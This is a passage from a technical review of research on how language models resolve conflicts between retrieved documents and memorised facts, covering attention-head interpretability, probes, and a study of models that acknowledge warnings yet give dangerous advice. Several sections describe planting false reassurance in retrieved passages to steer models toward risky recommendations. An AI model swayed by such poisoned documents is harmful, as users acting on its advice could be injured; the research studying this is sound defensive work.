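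No single property of a passage strongly predicted its score in DRUID. Both models followed refuting passages from fact-checking sites more closely than others, perhaps because fact-checkers write directly and address the exact claim. Llama followed long refuting passages less closely than short ones. These are correlations, and long passages may also be vaguer or harder to read, so shortening a safety notice might not make a model follow it more closely.

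Results from claim checking may not carry over to other tasks. Augenstein reports later work in which conflicts often pushed models towards the context in claim checking, while models relied more on memory for common-sense questions, where there were fewer conflicts. Her group's later comparison of methods also found that larger models use context better on average, so results from Llama and Pythia probably understate how well current models use it.

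### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

In the grid example, the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested that situation in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, using six question-answering datasets whose passages come from sources such as Wikipedia and news articles. They first asked each model the questions without a passage and kept only those where its answer was wrong and contradicted the passage. They then asked these questions again with the real passage supplied. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the passage, it was cholera.

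The three main models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases across models and datasets. The open-weight models Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B switched to the correct answer about 77% of the time on average, and to another answer that the scoring marked as wrong about 21% of the time. Many of these were not real mistakes. When the researchers read 100 of them from one dataset, 42 were in the wrong format and 23 were correct.

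GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its wrong answer 1.7% of the time on Natural Questions, whereas Jin and colleagues found a rate of 51%. Scoring could explain part of that gap, since strict scoring treats a correct but differently worded answer as if the model had kept its wrong one. When Kortukov and colleagues required an exact match and skipped their filtering, Llama2-7B's rate on Natural Questions rose from 1.4% to 7.3%, still far below 51%.

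The rates are probably also low because every prompt told the model to answer from the passage, usually by extracting the information directly from it. Instructions like that had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's tests. Each model also got a single passage that was sure to contain the answer, which DRUID suggests is unusual. The rates best describe cases where retrieval has worked perfectly and the developer has told the model to rely on the result.

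### When the passage repeats the old answer

In many of the remaining failures, the model's wrong answer also appeared in the passage. One question was about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. According to the passage, Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model had answered "Beyoncé" from memory and kept that answer.

Llama2-7B's old answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all the passages, depending on the dataset, but in 33% to 88% of the passages where the model failed to update its answer. When a passage contained the old answer, the model was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep that answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the increase reached 21 points on TriviaQA. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric bias.

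A passage that names several people is also harder to read, so they tested the explanation in two ways. First, they blanked out the start of the old answer wherever it appeared. Models then kept that answer slightly less often but didn't give more correct answers, so poor reading explains some of these failures. Second, they added the old answer after the passage, introduced by the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B's rate of keeping its answer rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. But they didn't try adding a different wrong answer, so the model may have just copied a name near the question, as the smallest Pythia model did in Fouilhé and colleagues' test with "not London".

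Documents about changes are especially likely to contain the old answer. Kortukov and colleagues checked this with FreshQA, a set of questions that includes many whose answers change over time. Of the web pages with the current answer, 23% to 34% also contained the model's own answer. Around half of those model answers were wrong, so roughly 10% to 21% of the pages contained the model's error alongside the current answer.

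A maintenance notice might well read "line 12, normally rated for full load, must carry no load until Friday". Mentioning the normal rating would make the notice clearer to an engineer, but it would also make a model with the same bias more likely to keep "full load" as its answer.

### Facts that change over time

Augenstein's finding that documents work less well on changing facts, where retrieval is needed most, comes from *DYNAMICQA* by Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024). They took questions from PopQA and used the number of Wikidata edits to each fact as a sign of how much it changes. They counted facts with more than one edit as temporal and compared 2,495 of these with 2,500 static ones. The passages were Wikipedia excerpts, either unaltered or with the answer swapped for a similar one, so the surrounding text was real even when the answer was false.

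All three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, adopted the passage's answer less often for temporal facts than for static ones. Llama-2 adopted it in 78.44% of cases for static facts and 60.96% for temporal ones. It repeated its own answer against the passage in only slightly more cases, 9.38% for temporal facts compared with 6.16% for static ones, so most of the drop in adoption must come from cases where it gave a third answer or had already agreed with the passage.

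Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a model learns several competing versions of a changing fact during training, and that a retrieved passage has to outweigh all of them. If so, how much a model's answers vary without a passage should correlate with the passage's effect, but for Llama-2 the correlation was almost zero (0.003).

Marjanović and colleagues found that the number of edits to a specific fact correlated with the passage's effect at −0.27, while the popularity of the subject correlated at only 0.10. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse, but he counted edits to the subject's whole Wikidata entry, and the popularity effect he found comes mostly from stable facts.

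The same problem affects the DYNAMICQA result, because its questions also come from PopQA. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* that 1,369 of the 2,495 "temporal" facts had an edit count of two, and some of those edits may have been corrections to facts that never changed. A rival dataset, MuLan, instead uses kinds of fact that change by nature, and in its tests these were *easier* to update than permanent ones.

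Dey and colleagues reproduced both results and then applied each study's method to the other's data. MuLan's result held up with realistic passages and the DYNAMICQA measure. Llama-2 adopted the passage's answer for 80% of changing facts and 70% of permanent ones. The DYNAMICQA result held up less well, since one of four models showed almost no difference under MuLan's measure. Google's newer Gemma 3 models showed no consistent pattern on MuLan. Changing facts were easier to update in the 4-billion-parameter model, but the 1-billion and 12-billion models showed almost no difference.

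Dey and colleagues conclude that the question is open. The DYNAMICQA finding may apply more to facts with a messy editing history than to facts that change in the world. MuLan's facts are closer to the state of a power line, and documents mostly worked at least as well on them as on permanent facts. But both datasets draw on Wikipedia and Wikidata, so neither tests changes as brief as a line going out of service for a day.

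## How a retrieved fact loses inside the network

Comparing a model's answers with and without a document can show that the document failed to change the answer, but not what happened inside the network. To study that, researchers change parts of a network while it runs and see how the answer changes. Most use small open-weight models and one-sentence conflicts, such as a prompt stating that the capital of Poland is London. In these models, a retrieved fact can push the network towards the right answer and still be outweighed by what the network learned in training.

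### How the two answers add up

Suppose the grid agent has read the notice, and its model must now continue the text "Line 12 can carry". At the last position in that text, the network holds a list of numbers, and every layer adds to it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, whose team also wrote *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, express this as

$$\mathbf{x}^{\ell} = \mathbf{x}^{\ell-1} + \mathbf{a}^{\ell} + \mathbf{m}^{\ell}$$

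Here **x**^ℓ is the list after layer ℓ, **a**^ℓ is what the attention part adds, and **m**^ℓ is what the feed-forward part adds. The attention part consists of several parallel heads. Each head gives a weight to every earlier position in the text and adds a transformed copy of the information there, mostly from the positions with the highest weights. A head that gives a high weight to "no load" in the notice can bring that information to the last position.

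After the last layer, the network converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where *z_i* is the logit of token *i*. Because the list is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step near the end. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each head or feed-forward layer contributed to "full" and how much to "no".

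As a toy example, say that memory adds 4.0 to the logit of "full", the notice adds 3.0 to the logit of "no", and no other token has a meaningful chance. Then

$$P(\text{full}) = \frac{e^{4.0}}{e^{4.0} + e^{3.0}} = \frac{54.6}{54.6 + 20.1} \approx 73\%$$

Without the notice, "no" would have a logit of 0 and a probability of about 2%. The notice raises that probability to 27%, but a model that always picks the most likely token would still write "full".

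The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If memory added 14.0 and the notice 13.0, "full" would still get 73%, so even a strong signal from the notice can lose. For "no" to win, either the notice has to add more than memory does, or something has to reduce what memory adds.

### How researchers find the parts responsible

Attribution, the simplest technique, measures how much an attention head adds to each token's logit. It doesn't change the network, so it can't show whether the answer depends on that head. Ablation tests this by setting a component's output to zero and measuring how the answer changes. Activation patching runs the model on two different prompts and copies a component's output from one run into the other.

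Causal mediation analysis makes the logic of patching explicit. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, use this formula for the indirect effect of a component:

$$\mathrm{IE} = Y(X \leftarrow 0,\; M(X \leftarrow 1)) - Y(X \leftarrow 0)$$

In the grid example, *X* could be the wording of the notice, with 0 for "full load" and 1 for "no load". *M* is the output of the component under study, and *Y* is how strongly the model favours "no" over "full". A researcher runs the model on the "no load" notice, saves *M*, and inserts it into a run on the "full load" notice. If *Y* rises, that component carries some of the information in the notice.

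### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Yu, Merullo and Pavlick ran the original version of the capital-city experiment that Fouilhé and colleagues later repeated on 31 models. They used attribution on 200 prompts to check all 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b. Some heads consistently pushed the output toward the capital the model remembered (memory heads), and others pushed it toward the capital given in the prompt (in-context heads, or context heads in later work).

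They then multiplied the output of a single memory head by −0.7 and ran all 62,992 prompts. The model used the city in the prompt 86.2% of the time, up from 26%, and the remembered city 4% of the time, down from 43%. A negative multiplier reverses what the head adds, so this is a stronger intervention than removing the head.

That head does not control the choice between memory and context for all kinds of facts. Strengthening it raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%, possibly because feed-forward layers also store the facts. Its weights mostly promoted geographical words. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer in-context answers and more invalid ones.

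Jin and colleagues traced the whole route in two other small models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Removing early feed-forward layers did the most damage at the positions of the words in the prompt, while removing attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, at the last position. Their account has three stages:

1. Early feed-forward layers add associations to the words in the prompt, such as facts about a country to the country's name.
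2. Attention brings the question to the last position.
3. Late attention heads bring the candidate answers there, with memory heads supplying the remembered one and context heads the one in the passage.

According to Jin and colleagues, attention supplies both the document's answer and the remembered one. This corrects the simpler view that attention supplies only the document's answer and feed-forward layers supply the remembered one.

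The passage itself can also make the remembered answer more likely. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention from the last position to the false capital in the passage made the remembered answer more likely, as expected. But blocking attention to the country's name in the passage made it less likely, so the model was partly using that name to recall the answer. If the grid agent's model works similarly, the words "line 12" in the notice could help it recall "full load".

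Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL one passage that supported its memory and one that contradicted it. The model gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time, but mostly by copying it from the supporting passage. An agent that retrieves both the old capacity sheet and the notice might likewise seem to answer from memory when it is partly copying from the old sheet.

"Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict" tested whether certain attention heads cause a model to favor its memory or the retrieved passage. The experiment removed either memory heads, which recall facts learned in training, or context heads, which draw on the passage, in eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. On prompts about capital cities, removing context heads raised the average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the use of the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%. These heads may also have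 other functions that the experiment didn't measure.

Other studies also place the decisive competition late in the network. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the running total after each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. *Where Knowledge Collides* traced conflicts between contradictory facts within a model's memory to a small set of heads in the last few layers. Its results suggest, though not conclusively, that separate groups of components retrieve different facts and that the strongest signal decides the answer.

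### Attending to the right passage and still getting it wrong

Most of these experiments used template sentences. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, instead studied answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked statements that the retrieved text contradicted or didn't support. They ran Llama-2-7B-chat on these examples and calculated two scores:

- For each attention head, the context score measures how similar the passage tokens with the highest weights are to the token the model is writing.
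- For each feed-forward layer, the parametric knowledge score measures how much the layer changes the model's prediction of the next token.

In answers with marked errors, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had lower average context scores than in other answers, and the late feed-forward layers changed the predictions more. The heads most closely linked to errors were often copying heads, whose weights tend to reproduce whatever token they attend to.

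The researchers then took cases where the model had answered correctly and replaced the attention weights of 32 copying heads with random ones. In a separate test, they multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of the correct answers more than the same changes to nearby components did. Sun and colleagues conclude that errors occur when copying fails and when feed-forward layers add too much remembered content.

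Copying could fail because the heads attend to the wrong text, or because the network later loses the information they copy. To distinguish these, Sun and colleagues found the part of the passage that received the most attention as the model wrote each error, and asked GPT-4o whether that part revealed the conflict. It did in 77.5% of cases. They take this to mean that the network usually loses the information after attending to it. They suggest that other heads may suppress the copied information, but they did not test this.

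The 77.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because attention to a passage doesn't show that the answer depends on it. *Learning What Matters* (2026) gave models an obsolete record and a current one about the same fact. Models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters answered nearly every question, but on about half of them they paid more attention to the obsolete record than to the current one they answered from. A grid agent could likewise attend to the notice without the notice affecting its answer much.

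The parametric knowledge score has a similar weakness, because a feed-forward layer that changes the prediction may be adding a remembered fact or processing what attention has just brought in. Together, the two scores separated correct answers from faulty ones moderately well on RAGTruth, with an AUC of about 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Checking whether the passage is relevant

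Farahani and Johansson studied ATLAS, a RAG system whose developers trained the language model together with its retriever. They selected questions that ATLAS could answer correctly both with and without a document, then replaced the right answer in the document with a false one. ATLAS usually copied the false answer.

Farahani and Johansson then measured indirect effects layer by layer. In the early layers, the words naming the subject ("Sweden") and the relation ("capital") mattered most. In later layers, the words of the answer mattered more. They interpret this as two steps, in which the model first checks whether the passage is relevant and then copies the answer from it. During copying, the middle feed-forward layers had larger effects than attention, which is more evidence that feed-forward layers don't only supply memory.

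The relevance check can be crude. For the question "What is the capital of Sweden?", ATLAS gave these answers:

| What the passage stated about Milan | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's official capital from 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Italy's official capital from 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Capital from 1634, with no country given | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Famous in Sweden from 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |

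ATLAS copied "Milan" with the most confidence from the last passage, which names Sweden but doesn't mention a capital. With the third passage, which is about a capital but doesn't name the country, ATLAS answered from memory.

This suggests that a model might ignore the line 12 notice for a reason that has little to do with how well it remembers the old load. The notice might name line 12 only in its heading, so the retrieved chunk could say "no load until Friday" without naming the line. A model like ATLAS might then treat the chunk as irrelevant.

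Farahani and Johansson got similar results with documents that ATLAS had actually retrieved, though they kept only those that mentioned one subject and one possible answer. They caution that language models not trained alongside a retriever may assess relevance differently.

### Heads that change roles

If memory heads and context heads were fixed parts, a head that favours memory in one conflict should favour it in another. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this on Google's Gemma-2b in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. They gave the model the same kind of false claim about a capital, either as a single sentence or as a coherent paragraph with supporting detail.

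The four heads selected were those whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital in the one-sentence version. The table shows the change for each head.

| Head (layer, number) | One sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With one sentence, all four heads were holding the false capital back. With the paragraph, two of them were helping it. (Li and colleagues label the four "context heads", but a head whose removal helps the passage is working for memory in that prompt. The reversal is the same whichever label one uses.)

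Whole layers were no more consistent. Across 26 layers, Li and colleagues found only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block whose removal made the remembered answer more likely in all three situations: with no conflict, with a one-sentence conflict and with a paragraph-long conflict.

The effects of separate changes also didn't add up. When the unmodified model was given a false paragraph, the probability of the correct remembered answer was 0.03. Changing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and changing the top three raised it to 0.24. Changing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, even though each of those heads helped when changed alone. A likely reason is that later heads respond to the output of earlier ones, so changing an early head can change what a later one does.

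Li and colleagues call the underlying phenomenon superposition, meaning that the same head carries both the remembered answer and the one from the context. They show how it can arise in a toy transformer with two layers and one head in each. The network has to learn two tasks: recalling a stored fact about a subject, and repeating whatever token followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. Its second head can do both. When a prompt calls for both at once, the remembered answer wins if

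$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

*C*₁ and *C*₂ set how strongly the head attends to the token after the trigger and to the subject. *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly it then outputs the copied token and the stored fact. All four numbers belong to the same head, so removing that head would remove both signals. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce such a head.

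The toy network also shows how a head can change roles. Removing the first head takes away the information the second needs for copying, so the second outputs the stored fact instead, even though its weights have not changed.

The arithmetic in the line 12 example still works because the layers' outputs add up, but the 4.0 from memory and the 3.0 from the notice don't have to come from separate parts of the network. A single head may contribute to both, and rewriting the notice could change either number. "Memory head" is therefore best read as describing what a head does on a particular kind of prompt, and a developer can't safely assume that switching off such heads would make a model follow its documents.

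### How a passage can suppress recall

In the toy example, the notice and memory each add a fixed amount. Experiments in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) suggest that a passage can also reduce what memory adds. The experiments used vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A typical prompt stated in words that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo and then asked where the tower is, either naming it or showing a picture of it.

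Models relied on memory more often when the question used a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time if the question named the building and 83% if it showed a picture. The gap varied widely between models and types of question, and for some types there was none.

To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the building's name to the false statement, which made the remembered answer much more likely. When they also restored the feed-forward outputs at the name to their normal values, most of that increase disappeared. So when the model processes the name, early attention to the passage normally stops the feed-forward layers from fully recalling the old fact.

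The same block had little effect for pictures. Paraselli and colleagues argue that the network needs more layers to identify what a picture shows, and by then the feed-forward layers have already recalled the fact. In support of this, copying the late-layer version of the picture back into the first layer brought the rate of remembered answers close to the rate for names.

In the toy example, suppression would mean that the notice adds 3.0 to "no" and also cuts memory's contribution to "full" from 4.0 to, say, 1.0, which would raise the probability of "no" from 27% to 88%. An agent that reads diagrams might suppress the old fact too late if it identifies line 12 on a picture of the grid while the notice names the line in text.

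A model can also give a claim more or less weight depending on how the passage presents it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) compared prompts stating that grass is "definitely purple" with prompts calling the same claim an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim about 90% of the time when it was stated confidently and 14% when it was called a rumour.

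Shih and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that tracked this difference in authority. In eight layers, they swapped the values along it between matched pairs of prompts. This closed 68% of the gap in behaviour between the paired prompts in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swapping along random directions closed almost none. Each percentage is the sum of the effects of swapping both ways. On average, a single swap moved the model's behaviour only about 15% to 34% of the way to its behaviour on the other prompt, so much of the effect must depend on something else.

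The direction was also specific to the task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from materials. In a test on states and countries, a direction learned from one task could identify authority almost perfectly in the other, but changing it in any single layer shifted the model's choice by less than four percentage points. Information that a researcher can read from a network may therefore have little influence on the answer, so a probe alone cannot show that the model uses the information it detects.

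A signal that loses remains in the network. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested nine models on statements followed by corrections, such as a meeting moved from Thursday to Monday. In eight of them, with up to 70 billion parameters, the probability of the withdrawn day relative to the correct one was about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in a control prompt, where "Thursday" referred to a dinner. In six models, the old value reached the answer through later positions in the text, including the correction itself. Both values came from the context, so the experiment didn't test memory, but it may help explain Kortukov and colleagues' finding that models keep an old answer more often when the passage repeats it.

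### From template sentences to long passages and large models

Answers to the capital-city prompts are easy to trace because they are usually a word or two long and the claim is a single sentence. A maintenance notice may state a date, a condition and an exception, which the agent has to combine into an action. In a longer answer, memory and context also compete at each token, and an early token can affect all the later ones.

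Lengthening the retrieved text can change whether a model answers from it or from memory. In tests by Jin and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B answered from memory 46% of the time when the false capital appeared in a single sentence, and 96% of the time when gpt-3.5-turbo had rewritten the claim as a document. In tests by Li and colleagues, coherent paragraphs reduced the same model's answers from memory from 22% to zero. The two studies wrote their passages and prompts differently, so the attention heads involved in one may not be the same as those involved in the other.

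Some findings from single sentences carry over to documents. When Jin and colleagues removed the memory heads they had found with single sentences, LLaMA2-7B's use of the rewritten documents rose from 4% to 73%. On Natural Questions with five retrieved passages, however, their method produced an average gain of only 6.2 points in the share of correct answers recovered. The measures differ, but one would expect a smaller gain if realistic questions involve more than these heads.

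When an agent reasons before acting and writes "line 12 is under maintenance", its later steps can draw on that sentence as well as on the notice. But reasoning isn't a reliable remedy. When Paraselli and colleagues told three models to reason step by step, remembered answers fell by about 29 points in Ministral-3-8B for both names and pictures, but rose by about 11 points in Gemma-3-12B for names.

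The largest current models are harder to study because these methods need access to a network's internal activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models. They also behave differently from the small models. GPT-2 XL answered from memory 59% of the time when given a single false sentence about a capital, whereas Jeripity Venkata found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed nearly every false sentence when it appeared alone. The questions were different, but a mechanism that explains why GPT-2 XL answers from memory despite such a sentence may rarely determine the answer in the newer models.

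A larger model can behave differently from a smaller one in the same family. For buildings shown in pictures, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country 83% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B did so only 3% of the time. Size alone doesn't explain the change, because larger Qwen and Ministral models still relied on memory more for pictures than for names.

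## Models that detect a warning and do not act on it

A model can acknowledge a warning and still act against it, as some computer-operating agents do with hazards on their screens. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu and colleagues looked for this by having models read contradictory documents and then give advice.

### Four turns and a decision

The study used six invented conversations about risky decisions, each with four questions from the user. In one, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D, then whether high doses are safe without medical supervision. In the third turn, called the conflict turn, the user points out that some sources call high doses safe while others mention kidney damage, and asks which are correct. The final question is what daily dose to take. Other conversations end with the user asking whether to move all retirement savings into cryptocurrency, or whether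 to switch off security logging.

At each turn, a retriever fetched five documents from a store of 2,000 Wikipedia passages. Documents from earlier turns stayed in the prompt, up to a limit of 12. Yu and colleagues had added false reassurance to the start of 30% of the passages, such as a claim that the World Health Organization had confirmed complete safety. The planted text therefore contradicts a true warning, as if the grid agent had retrieved the maintenance notice along with a memo claiming that experts had cleared line 12 for full load. Because the passages came from general encyclopedia articles, the clearest warning in the prompt may often have been the user's message in the conflict turn.

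The main tests covered four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Later tests added two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

A program scored acknowledgement by searching each answer in the conflict turn for words such as "however". A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored danger by rating each answer from 0 to 3, with 2 or 3 counting as dangerous. Its ratings barely agreed with those of human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.12), so two people also labelled samples of the answers. The table shows how often each model acknowledged the conflict and how often its final answer was dangerous.

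| Model | Acknowledged | Acknowledged, not counting "however" | Dangerous, automated judge | Dangerous, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 22% | 55% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 21% | 67% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 4% | 18% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 11% | 39% | 11% |

Whether a model had acknowledged the conflict made little difference to how often its final answer was dangerous. The difference ranged from −9 to +6 percentage points across models on the automated ratings, and was about 2 points or less on the human ratings. The human sample had only 50 answers per model, few of them dangerous, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Between 41% and 68% of the acknowledgements were counted because of the word "however", which a model can write without having noticed any conflict.

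### Whether single questions overstate safety

Yu and colleagues also tested the models on single questions, with false reassurance in about half of the retrieved documents. The automated judge rated only 3% to 15% of those answers dangerous. In the conversations, it rated 53% to 94% of answers dangerous in the conflict turn and 18% to 67% in the final turn. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was at most 7% on single questions but 67% in the final turn of a conversation. The researchers conclude that single-question tests make a RAG system look safer than it is.

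The size of that effect is very uncertain. Human raters put the rate of danger in the final turn at 6% to 18%, only slightly higher than the judge's rates for single questions. The judge most often erred by treating an answer that discussed a risk as if it endorsed the risky action, and the conflict turn explicitly asks the model to discuss a risk.

The false documents may not explain most of the rise either. Yu and colleagues varied when the false text could appear (in every turn, only early, only late and so on), and the final danger rate was high on every schedule for the Qwen models. They take this to mean that one well-timed false document is enough to cause the failure. But every schedule allowed the false text at some point, so there is no baseline without it. When the researchers used their own labels to remove the false documents from the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell only from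 67% to 56%. The rest could come from the leading final questions, the model's own earlier answers, or the judge.

### Instructions to be careful

Yu and colleagues tried adding four instructions to the last two turns. Each told the model to do one of the following: be sceptical of the documents, express uncertainty when they conflicted, prefer the most recently retrieved ones, or list and weigh the contradictions before answering. All four made every model acknowledge conflicts more often, in one case 99% of the time.

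The instructions' effect on safety depended on the model. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to express uncertainty cut its rate of dangerous final answers from 67% to 35% by automated scoring and from 15% to 8% by human rating. All four instructions raised Llama-3-8B's automated rate, from 39% to between 47% and 55%. Telling Mistral-7B to list contradictions first raised its automated rate from 18% to 57%, but human raters found no increase (6% without the instruction and 5% with it). The raters labelled only 25 answers per condition, so even the drop they found for Qwen2.5-7B reflects only a few answers.

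*Cordon-MAS* (2026) tested a similar instruction, which told a model to check its documents for contradictions and ignore suspicious claims. The model then endorsed planted falsehoods 24% of the time, down from 34%. The paper presents the remaining failures as confirmation that models do not reliably act on what they detect, but the model may not have detected the contradiction in those cases.

### Larger models

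In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of answers that an automated judge rated dangerous rose with model size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94% at 32 billion. For the largest model, the judge gave that rating to every final answer that acknowledged the conflict. Telling this model to express uncertainty raised the share of answers that acknowledged the conflict from 43% to 92%, but lowered the share rated dangerous only from 94% to 87%.

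The human-labelled results used to check this trend are inconsistent. Yu and colleagues report that 10 of the 11 conversations in which the 32-billion-parameter model acknowledged the conflict ended in a dangerous recommendation. They also report that 24% of the 25 answers in the sample were dangerous, which is only six answers, so the two figures can't both be right. When Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged the conflict, 14% of conversations ended dangerously in one human-labelled sample and 54% in another.

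The closed models are also evidence against a general trend of more capable models being more dangerous. With no added instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave dangerous final answers at most 0.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose to 39% when the prompt told it to list contradictions first, but the same instruction had also appeared to harm Mistral-7B, and that effect disappeared when humans rated the answers.

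### How a probe works

To find out whether a model registers a warning that it doesn't act on, researchers have to look inside it, usually with a probe. Suppose they want to know whether the grid agent's model has encoded the maintenance notice. They could run it on a thousand prompts, half with a notice that is in force and half with one that has expired, and save the activations at one layer, often at the last token. A linear probe then computes

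$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** holds one weight for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into the probability *p*. Training adjusts **w** and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for notices in force and close to 0 for expired ones. The researchers then test the probe on prompts not used in training.

High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information. The model may still not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it could be left over from earlier processing.

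A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the notices in force happened to be longer than the expired ones, the probe could learn to detect length. Researchers therefore often train a second classifier on the text alone. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of how the model processes the text.

### A fact encoded but not used

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can encode the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. A typical prompt set one key to "apple", added hundreds of tokens of filler, set a second key to "banana", and then asked for the first key's value. Models with 2 to 3 billion parameters often gave the wrong word. When Qwen2.5-3B did so, a probe on its last layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

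This goes further than the earlier probes by Lu and colleagues, which recovered only the position of the right item. Karim and colleagues also show how such a result can prove that information is going unused. They use mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *B* reduces uncertainty about *A*:

$$I(V; H) - I(V; Y) \;\geq\; I(V; f(H)) - I(V; Y)$$

*V* is the right answer, *H* is the activations, *Y* is the model's choice among the possible answers, and *f*(*H*) is the probe's guess. The left side is the information about the right answer that the activations contain but the model's choice does not reflect. The probe's guess can't contain more information about the right answer than the activations do, so the left side is positive whenever the guess is more informative than the model's choice.

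Repeating the right pairing near the question almost eliminated the errors. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. The information was therefore already available, and the model could use it when it appeared nearby. But the pairings were arbitrary, so these errors involved no conflict with parametric knowledge, and Karim and colleagues do not claim the same mechanism explains failures with real documents.

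### Inside the monitoring-control gap

Yu and colleagues call their result a "monitoring-control gap", borrowing the terms from cognitive science. Monitoring means recognising one's own uncertainty, and control means adjusting one's behaviour accordingly. They argue, from two kinds of internal evidence, that the model represents the danger and attends to it but fails when selecting an action.

The first is a probe that used Qwen2.5-7B's activations in the conflict turn to predict whether the judge would rate the *final* answer dangerous. It did not test whether those activations encoded a warning. Its best accuracy was 64.5%, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layer and declined in deeper ones, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the information fails to reach the layers that plan the action. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have recognised the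 topic. The data came from only six conversations, and if some topics led to dangerous answers more often than others, recognising the topic could be enough to beat chance. An early layer is likely to contain that kind of surface information.

The second is attention. When the model wrote dangerous final answers, it gave two to four times as much relative attention to words such as "however" and "conflicting" from the conflict turn as when it wrote safe ones. This counts against the idea that later text had drawn attention away from the contradiction. But these words only signal that sources disagree, without stating the danger. Attention is also weak evidence of influence, as *Learning What Matters* showed.

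The phrase therefore describes what the models write better than what happens inside them. Many answers mention a conflict but still recommend the dangerous option. It is still unclear whether the network also registers the danger internally and then fails to use that information. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their internal evidence is correlational and that testing the idea would require intervening on the activations.

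### Testing whether the model uses the information

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes one such intervention, amnesic probing. Researchers find the information with a probe, erase it from the activations, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The erasure has to remove all of the information without damaging anything else. Early results showed that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily show how much the information matters to the task.

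An overridden fact needs a more sensitive version of the test, because the model may give the same answer with or without it. In the earlier toy example, memory's 4.0 for "full" outweighed the notice's 3.0 for "no". There are two possibilities:

- **The network uses the notice, but memory outweighs it.** Erasing the signal lowers the probability of "no" from 27% to about 2%. Strengthening it from 3.0 to 5.0 raises the probability to 73% and changes the answer.
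- **The network encodes the notice but does not use it.** Erasing the signal changes nothing.

The answer is "full" in both cases until someone strengthens the signal. A probe could read the notice equally well in both cases too.

Probes and interventions can disagree in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could recover the count from the activations for the parts of the input that showed the objects, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them flipped the answer, even though a probe recovered little about the count. A model may therefore use information that a probe fails to find.

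### Reading which source an answer came from

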